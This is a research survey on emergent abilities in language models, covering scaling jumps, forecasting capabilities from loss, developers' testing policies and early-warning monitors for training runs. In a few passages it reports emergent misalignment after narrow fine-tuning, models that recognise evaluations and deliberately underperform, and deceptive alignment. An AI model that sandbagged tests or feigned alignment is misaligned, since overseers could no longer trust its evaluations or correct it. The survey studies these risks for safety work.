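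Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found another reason overall scores can stay flat at first. As models grew, they initially improved on easy questions and got worse on hard ones, and later both trends reversed. If accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent on the easy half of a test and falls from 20 to 10 percent on the hard half, the average stays at 30. Overall scores rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Plotting the two groups separately would show the opposing trends that the average hides.

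Even where the objection is right, the thresholded score may be the one that matters for safety. A malicious program with one wrong instruction may do nothing, so the danger depends on whether the whole program works. A developer could still use a smooth per-token accuracy curve to see that the model was approaching the steep part of the exact-match curve. Similarly, in modular addition, a circuit grows gradually while accuracy is flat.

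A low exact-match score can also be falsely reassuring. At a per-token accuracy of 0.7, about one attempt in 35 gets a ten-token answer right. But someone who can check each result and try again has about a 94 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

### Scale or luck

Both sides of this dispute mostly relied on one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained many networks that differed only in their random seed. On several tasks, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned the ability and those that had not, with few in between.

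| Task | Seeds per setting | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Add 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 | Successful runs first appear at 3 layers, or at 2 attention heads per layer |
| Count through 60 numbers after training on up to 30 | 250 | Two groups at many sizes, but no failing group in the largest networks |
| Answer MMLU questions (Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters) | 80 | Two groups when MMLU makes up 10 percent of the training data |
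| Turn statements into questions | 80 | One group at 3 layers, two at 6 layers |

In the addition task, the most common result jumped from failure to success as the networks grew. But the share of networks with more than 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those networks. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where success first became possible. Beyond that minimum size, increasing a network's size mainly raised its chance of exceeding 20 percent accuracy.

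Training many language models from scratch would have been too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started with a trained model. They reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU, most runs scored near zero. With 10 percent, some stayed near zero and the rest scored at least 25 percent, the score for guessing. Above 20 percent, every run scored about 25 percent or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10 percent MMLU.

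A score near zero on a four-option test means the model isn't giving valid answers, because random choices would earn 25 percent. The split is therefore mostly between models that had learned the answer format and models that had not. It is weaker evidence of a jump in knowledge or reasoning.

The grammar task comes closer to testing what the network had learned. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb, "does". A network that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. On test sentences where the two rules give different questions, three-layer networks scored around 70 percent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. The larger networks followed a rule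 more reliably, but which rule they followed depended partly on the random seed.

The two groups remained under continuous metrics. For MMLU with 10 percent of the data, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses on the answers formed a single group (*p* < 0.001). The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 seeds, however, had a single smooth peak.

Training only one model at each size can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose five model sizes, from smallest to largest, have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent chance of learning some ability. If a developer trains one model of each size, there is a 57 percent chance of a single clean jump from failure to success, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In about 41 percent of cases, the ability would appear at one size and be missing at a larger one. Even if size made no difference and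 two models each had a 50 percent chance, the smaller would fail and the larger succeed a quarter of the time.

A single run therefore can't show whether a jump was due to scale or luck. Repeating the small runs helps, but even if ten small models all fail, the true chance of success at that size could be as high as 26 percent.

Researchers don't know how much the random seed matters for the largest models, because nobody trains dozens of them. The closest evidence from ordinary pretraining comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who tested Pythia models and found that some of the smaller ones never learned the repeated sequence, while the largest all did. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that is easily large enough to learn one ability can be barely large enough to learn another. The seed might still determine whether a frontier model learns a dangerous ability at the limit of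 what it can learn.

Baherwani and colleagues also suggest why size improves the odds. They trained small transformers to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in sudden drops, and the one they examined closely came when two attention heads together learned which inputs one output needed. The order and timing of the drops differed between seeds. When they biased the attention toward the right inputs from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. The hard part was evidently finding the right inputs, and networks with more heads found them more efficiently.

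### Forecasts from smaller models

Using pretraining loss instead of model size can make jumps more predictable. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and two versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

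This also explains how a smooth loss curve can produce a jump with size. If *N* is the number of parameters, the loss follows roughly

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*,

so an ability that needs a loss below *η* appears at about

*N* = *N*₀(*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*).

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in small networks that learn to continue sequences from their prompt. Larger networks acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but mostly at the same loss. The smallest network acquired one ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the other networks did.

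Developers can use the loss threshold to make forecasts only if they already know its value, and Du and colleagues found the value of 2.2 by observing models cross it. The same value wouldn't apply to a model with different training data or a different tokeniser, because the two models' losses aren't comparable.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to estimate the threshold before any model had crossed it. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. They modelled the score as flat until the loss *L* falls below a threshold *E*, which depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

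score = *A* · max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*, with *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

They fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Then they reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the threshold without fine-tuning. They tested the prediction on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four benchmarks, the method predicted the true threshold to within 0.1 nats. It worked up to 4.3 times the compute ahead for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning). For GSM8K, a forecast made with somewhat more compute was off by more than 0.1 nats, so the best case overstates how dependable the method is.

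In a further experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2, which could solve almost none of the problems in a hard programming test at 70 billion parameters, would begin to solve them at about 325 billion. The loss at those two sizes differed by only about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats near that scale could mean a factor of two or more in model size. Nobody could check this forecast, and larger models did acquire the ability on all four of the other benchmarks. The study therefore can't show how often the method would predict an ability that larger models never acquire.

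Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, took a different approach and measured very low success rates directly. Their method, PassUntil, draws answers from a model until one or two are correct, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts per question. The success rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. If it follows

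success rate = exp(−*cN*^(−*α*)),

then log(−log(success rate)) is a straight line when plotted against log *N*, and a researcher can extend the line to larger models.

The line was fitted to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. One prediction used a single curve for the whole test. Another used a separate curve for each question, with the loss on the correct answer helping with questions that small models almost never solved. HumanEval is a programming test, and the two series of models were trained on different data.

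| Test | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 21.3% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

The researchers emphasise the error of 0.05 percent, but it is the best of eight results. The larger model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for fitting, and used about 2.6 times the training compute. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide the low success rates it is meant to detect.

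On five of eight other tasks, success rose faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a large model may contain several circuits for the same task. Each circuit's success might follow its own straight line, and if the model relies on whichever circuit works best, one with a steeper line would eventually overtake the others. A forecast from small models would then follow the shallower line and underestimate the large model. A curve based on two circuits fit the data better, but it has more adjustable parameters, and the researchers did not look for the circuits inside the models.

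Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how far such forecasts can be trusted. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 percent). Performance on the others was noisy, got worse with scale, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Measuring the loss on a different text collection could reverse which training data looked better. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used some of the same training data.

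Results pooled across many models look more encouraging. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between how poorly 31 language models predicted text and how well they did on 12 benchmarks. But many individual tasks can be irregular even when the overall trend is strong, and a developer worried about one dangerous ability needs a forecast for that ability.

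*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) makes the loss more specific by giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular ability, which improved predictions for larger models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses many different models to estimate an upper limit on performance after further training. For safety, an upper limit is more useful than an average, although one based on existing models may miss an ability that none of them has. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction across scale as a challenge.

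### Benchmark jumps and internal structure

The word "emergent" causes some of the confusion about jumps and world models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that some researchers use it for sudden gains with scale, and others for any ability a model wasn't explicitly trained to have, including world models. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is emergent in the second sense, but the experiments on it did not show a sudden gain with scale.

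A benchmark jump alone is weak evidence that a world model has formed. It could also come from strict scoring, learning the answer format, or a lucky seed. Even if the larger model has a structure the smaller one lacks, that structure may have formed gradually.

Fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, may build something new or bring out what the model already had. Snell and colleagues say they don't know which explains the shift in their thresholds.

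A smooth curve or a high score doesn't rule out a major internal difference between models. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, every one-layer network was nearly perfect on sequences of the lengths it had trained on but failed on longer ones. On a benchmark with only familiar lengths, these networks would have scored the same as deeper ones that had learned to count beyond those lengths.

Benchmarks are more informative when different internal solutions would give different answers. On the unicorn sentences, for example, a score of 100 or zero identifies the rule that a network's behaviour follows, though not how the network represents the sentence. Baherwani and colleagues tied the jump in the score to a change inside the network by swapping attention between checkpoints of the same Pythia run. But models of different sizes have different numbers of heads and layers, so there is no direct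 way to copy attention from one to another.

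## Monitoring a training run for dangerous capabilities

Researchers could train most of the networks discussed so far dozens of times, but a company trains a frontier model once, over weeks or months. During that run, the company would like to know whether the model is about to gain a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies now look for such abilities mainly by testing what the model can do.

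### What developers test, and when

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their first safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, they scheduled tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling and Anthropic at every fourfold increase, while Google DeepMind aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic also aimed for tests that would give a warning while a dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away.

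These schedules could leave much of a run untested. If tests fall at every *k*-fold increase in compute and the last one falls at the end of the run, the previous test came at 1/*k* of the total compute, so the final gap covers 1 − 1/*k* of the run. That is half the run for doublings, three quarters for fourfold increases and 83 percent for sixfold increases. The taxi network formed most of its map in less than a tenth of its run, a period that would fit within any of these gaps.

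Anthropic's early policy also tied the tests to a promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included a margin, but it depended on judgement. The company could keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

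The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. That determination may come long after the ability appeared. The main sections of the policy set no interval for tests during training and no numerical margin below a threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, though it suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

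One threshold in Anthropic's policy could not trigger an alarm within a single training run. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, and doubled progress would multiply it by 81. Evaluators would have to compare several generations of models to detect this acceleration.

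Anthropic plans to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, when it assesses how models tend to behave. The main sections of its policy do not describe an alarm based on internal measurements during training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers some monitoring during training, as part of a system that reviews activity afterward instead of blocking it. The report also acknowledges that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which it lists as a limitation of its case on misalignment.

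Behavioural tests are also becoming less informative. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how all three companies justify releasing their models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk. These bounds usually depend on the model failing certain tests, so they no longer hold once it passes. METR, an independent evaluator, found an example in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy tests, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The three-month period provides a kind of safety margin based on the employees' opinions.

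### Pretraining loss as a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, the average loss per token on unseen text, which any developer can already compute. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and warns that current tests may not cover them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay above them until they had met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

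This proposal is attractive because developers can use it without knowing which ability will emerge, but this also means a developer who reached the limit would not know what to test for.

Loss also does not always fall at a steady rate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Successive models would take about 11 months to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but about seven weeks at the later one. A forecast based on the earlier models would therefore have greatly overestimated the time available to prepare.

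Comparing losses across companies is harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 700 on the same passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this particular problem.

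Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so an alarm based on pretraining loss would have missed it. A limit on pretraining loss might also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

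In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on perplexity would help but prefer other ways of slowing development. They note that Pachocki acknowledges the measure is detached from actionable evaluations, and they add that developers could game it. Pretraining loss seems most useful as a warning for deciding when to test more often.

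### Narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misalignment

The best-studied transition that bears directly on safety occurs during fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers can produce this effect, called emergent misalignment, in short runs that use little compute, so it is much easier to study than a capability that appears once in a frontier model.

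Later that year Turner and colleagues produced it with other narrow data, including bad medical advice, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They also managed it with a very small change to a model. They left the original parameters alone and trained a rank-1 adapter, which adds

Δ*y* = *b*(*a* · *x*)

to the output of one layer. Here *x* is the layer's input, *a* is the direction the adapter reads and *b* is the direction it writes. Everything the model learns in fine-tuning is in these two vectors, so the researchers could follow the learned direction from step to step. It rotated sharply over a short stretch of training, and the model's behaviour had a corresponding transition, which was clearest when they amplified the adapter's output. An ordinary test at the same checkpoint could therefore have missed a tendency that the model had already learned.

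Arnold and Lörch, also in 2025, measured changes in behaviour more carefully. They wrote order parameters as plain questions about a model's answers, such as how aligned or how verbose they were, and had a language model score the answers at successive checkpoints. They estimated how much of the total change in the model's output each question accounted for. The behaviour changed later in training than one would expect from the peak in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient.

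In those experiments, an internal signal came before the behaviour. The signal cannot yet serve as an alarm, because developers can recognise a peak only in hindsight and would need to know how often harmless fine-tuning produces a similar one. The scoring method may be more useful in practice. If the traits a developer has thought to ask about explain only a small part of the total change, the model is also changing in some way nobody is tracking.

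Nghiem and colleagues' monitor came closer to a usable warning, though mainly when fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters.

### Obstacles in a frontier run

For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows of a precursor. Howe could watch for previous-token heads because researchers had already worked out how induction heads use them. No one has a comparable account of how a model plans a cyberattack. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. Replacing such a specialist probably takes many separate skills, which might develop at different times, and the developer might not be watching the one that develops last.

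A general signal such as the local learning coefficient, which researchers have so far used mostly in hindsight, does not require a known precursor. But developers would still have to test it on repeated runs, which are expensive. The direct rental cost of training DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, was about $5.6 million. Repeating that run 30 times, as Howe did with two-layer networks, would cost about $167 million. A developer could calibrate the alarm on small models instead, but Howe's thresholds for grokking did not carry over even between two simple tasks.

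Negative runs would also be hard to produce. A developer could filter out everything about dangerous pathogens, much as Howe removed repetition to block copying, but a model might still learn some of the same abilities from general biology, which would make it unclear whether an alarm was false. Even with clean negative runs, a developer would need at least 59, all without an alarm, to show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, and at least 299 to show that it is at most 1 percent.

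The spacing of checkpoints is the easiest of these problems to fix. Public model suites often have large gaps, but a developer decides how often to save its own model, and it can record quick measurements without saving a checkpoint. Slow measurements are still a problem, because a developer will not run a dangerous-capability evaluation every few hundred steps if each one takes a week of staff time.

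Each new model also tends to come with new data, architecture and training methods. Changing the training recipe alone broke Howe's combined grokking alarm. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that frontier recipes can change enough within a year to break a trend that had held for several years.

A model can have an ability that its testers fail to bring out. Better prompts, fine-tuning or software tools may reveal it later, with no corresponding change in pretraining. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Anthropic's August risk report lists both stronger covert capabilities than expected and more widespread awareness of evaluations among the limitations of its assessment. In such cases, the apparent onset in a test score reflects when the testers found the ability or when the model showed it, so a forecast fitted to that date would be wrong.

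### How many alarms would be real

Even a fairly accurate detector will give mostly false alarms if the capabilities it monitors rarely emerge. Suppose a developer monitors 100 possible capabilities during a run, and 2 of them emerge. A detector that catches 90 percent of emerging capabilities gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alarms on average. If it also goes off for 5 percent of the other 98, it gives 4.9 false alarms, so only about 27 percent of its alarms are true.

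| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| 26% | 1.8 | 25.5 | 7% |

The last row uses the upper limit on the false-alarm rate of Howe's combined alarm in the trap language.

A monitor that checks the model repeatedly during a run has more chances to raise a false alarm. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor flagged 2.0 percent of safe checkpoints. If the errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 64 percent of safe runs with 50 checkpoints. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Requiring two alarms in a row would lower it further but would shorten the lead time.

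How much the false alarms matter depends on how the developer responds. Stopping a frontier run seven times for two real capabilities would be very expensive, and staff would soon start to ignore the alarm. If an alarm only prompts a closer test of one capability, the developer runs about seven such tests instead of 100. The more serious weakness is then that the alarm misses 10 percent of emerging capabilities. If the misses are independent, there is a 19 percent chance that the alarm misses at least one of the two, so the developer would still need scheduled tests.

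### Reactor vessels as a model

Supporters of early-warning research compare it to monitoring nuclear reactors. The steel vessel around a reactor core slowly becomes brittle as neutrons knock atoms out of place, and operators can't practically replace it, but no vessel has failed from embrittlement. Engineers use the steel's expected radiation exposure to predict how fast it will age. They check the prediction throughout the reactor's life, for example by testing samples of the steel or listening for the tiny stress waves that a growing crack gives off. As a vessel nears its limit, the operator can reduce power, heat the steel to reverse some of the damage, or retire the reactor.

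Reactor engineers combine a forecast, repeated measurements, a wide safety margin and a response agreed in advance, rather than relying on one perfect sensor. An AI developer could do the same now, even with mediocre signals.

Engineers place some of the steel samples closer to the reactor core than the vessel wall is, so the samples age faster and show the wall's future condition. Fine-tuning could similarly give an early view of a language model's future abilities, since Snell and colleagues found that it brings out an ability in weaker models. A developer could copy a checkpoint, briefly fine-tune the copy on a proxy for a dangerous task, and test it while the main run continues. This would also help reveal abilities that are present but hard to elicit. The copy might be dangerous, so the developer would have to guard it closely.

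Hennick and Corlouer's measure, the reduced density matrix, tracks how the losses on different examples vary together. They reason that a new ability affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should begin to rise and fall together before the average loss improves. The developer picks a set of probe examples, records the loss on each at regular intervals and computes the covariances between them over a sliding window. The warning signal is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues. With four examples whose losses fluctuate independently, each with variance 1, the eigenvalues are all 1 and their variance is 0. If the four losses are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 3.

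The measure gave an early signal in deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, without tuning for each case. But the researchers knew about all four transitions beforehand and could choose suitable examples for the probe set. The signal only reflects changes that affect the loss on those examples, so a developer who didn't think to include any related to a dangerous ability might see nothing when it formed. Choosing the examples becomes the hard part when a model can do thousands of things.

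Developers also have a reason to want internal signals even if behavioural tests remain more accurate for now. Barez and colleagues argue that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Measuring the model's internal state does not require the model to cooperate with a test.

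### Why faults are easier to catch than capabilities

Engineers can detect one kind of fault in a large training run thousands of steps before it affects the loss. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters that uses 1 billion of them for each token. They deliberately introduced a known fault in FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention. This fault can make rounding errors at low numerical precision lean consistently in one direction instead of cancelling out.

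After *n* errors, the consistent part has grown in proportion to *n*, but the random part only in proportion to √*n*. If the consistent part of each error is a hundredth the size of the random part, the two are equal after 10,000 errors, and after 40,000 the consistent part is twice as large. The recent changes to the weights should therefore become concentrated in a few directions. To look for this, the researchers computed how much the attention weights had changed over the past 500 steps,

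Δ*W* = *W*ₜ − *W*ₜ₋₅₀₀,

and measured how evenly the change was spread over different directions. One of their measures, stable rank, is *k* if the change is spread equally over *k* directions and 1 if it lies along a single one.

With the most severe fault, the stable rank of the changes to the weights was 51 percent of its value in a healthy run by step 15,000. The stable rank of the weights themselves was still at 96 percent, because the weights mostly reflect earlier training. The loss and the gradient norm were still falling, and the model's score on a reasoning benchmark was still improving. The loss did not start rising until about step 19,000.

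The researchers varied the severity of the fault by changing how many fraction bits they kept in two of the numbers FlashAttention uses. They also tracked how the weight changes affected the attention computation, which made the milder faults easier to see.

| Fraction bits kept | Shortfall from the healthy run in the spread of attention changes | Loss turns upward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 13% at step 15,000 | About step 19,000 |
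| 1 | 25.8% at step 35,000 | About step 36,000 |
| 2 | 9.9% at step 35,000 | No upturn reported |

The signal indicates a fault, but not when the loss will rise. A 13 percent shortfall appeared 4,000 steps before one upturn, while a shortfall twice as large appeared only 1,000 steps before another. An alarm set at 9 percent would have gone off in all three runs. The third run did have the fault, but its loss had not risen by the end of the experiment.

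Huang and colleagues did not fix a threshold in advance or measure false alarms in other healthy runs. They also needed a healthy run with the same settings for comparison, since the changes in a healthy model can be concentrated too. For a frontier model, this comparison could require paying for a second training run.

The other monitor measures entropy in the router, the part of the model that chooses which of 128 specialised blocks, called experts, should process each token. This entropy falls toward zero as the router puts all its weight on one expert. Training with too high a learning rate caused such a collapse, so the monitor can catch a badly set optimiser. The attention fault changed router entropy by less than 0.6 percent at step 15,000, so an engineer who saw only one of the two signals move would know where to look for the fault.

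Faults like these are easier to monitor for than capabilities because engineers know the mechanism before the run starts. They can work out what trace a rounding error should leave and build a monitor for it. They can also produce as many examples as they need. In *ATTNChecker* (2024), researchers injected numerical errors into the attention calculations of four language models, at about 5,000 randomly selected elements of each output matrix. To score each outcome, they only had to check whether the loss had become an invalid number. Researchers can't insert a capability such as pathogen design into a run thousands of times, and testing whether the model had acquired it would be difficult and possibly dangerous.

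It is also easier to respond to an alarm about a rounding error than to one about a dangerous capability. If engineers suspect a rounding error, they can return to an earlier checkpoint, raise the numerical precision and see whether the signal disappears, with little loss to the finished model. A dangerous capability often grows out of knowledge that the developer wants the model to have. For example, a model that gets better at finding flaws in software can help defenders as well as attackers. So even when an alarm is correct and early, the developer still has to decide whether to continue training.
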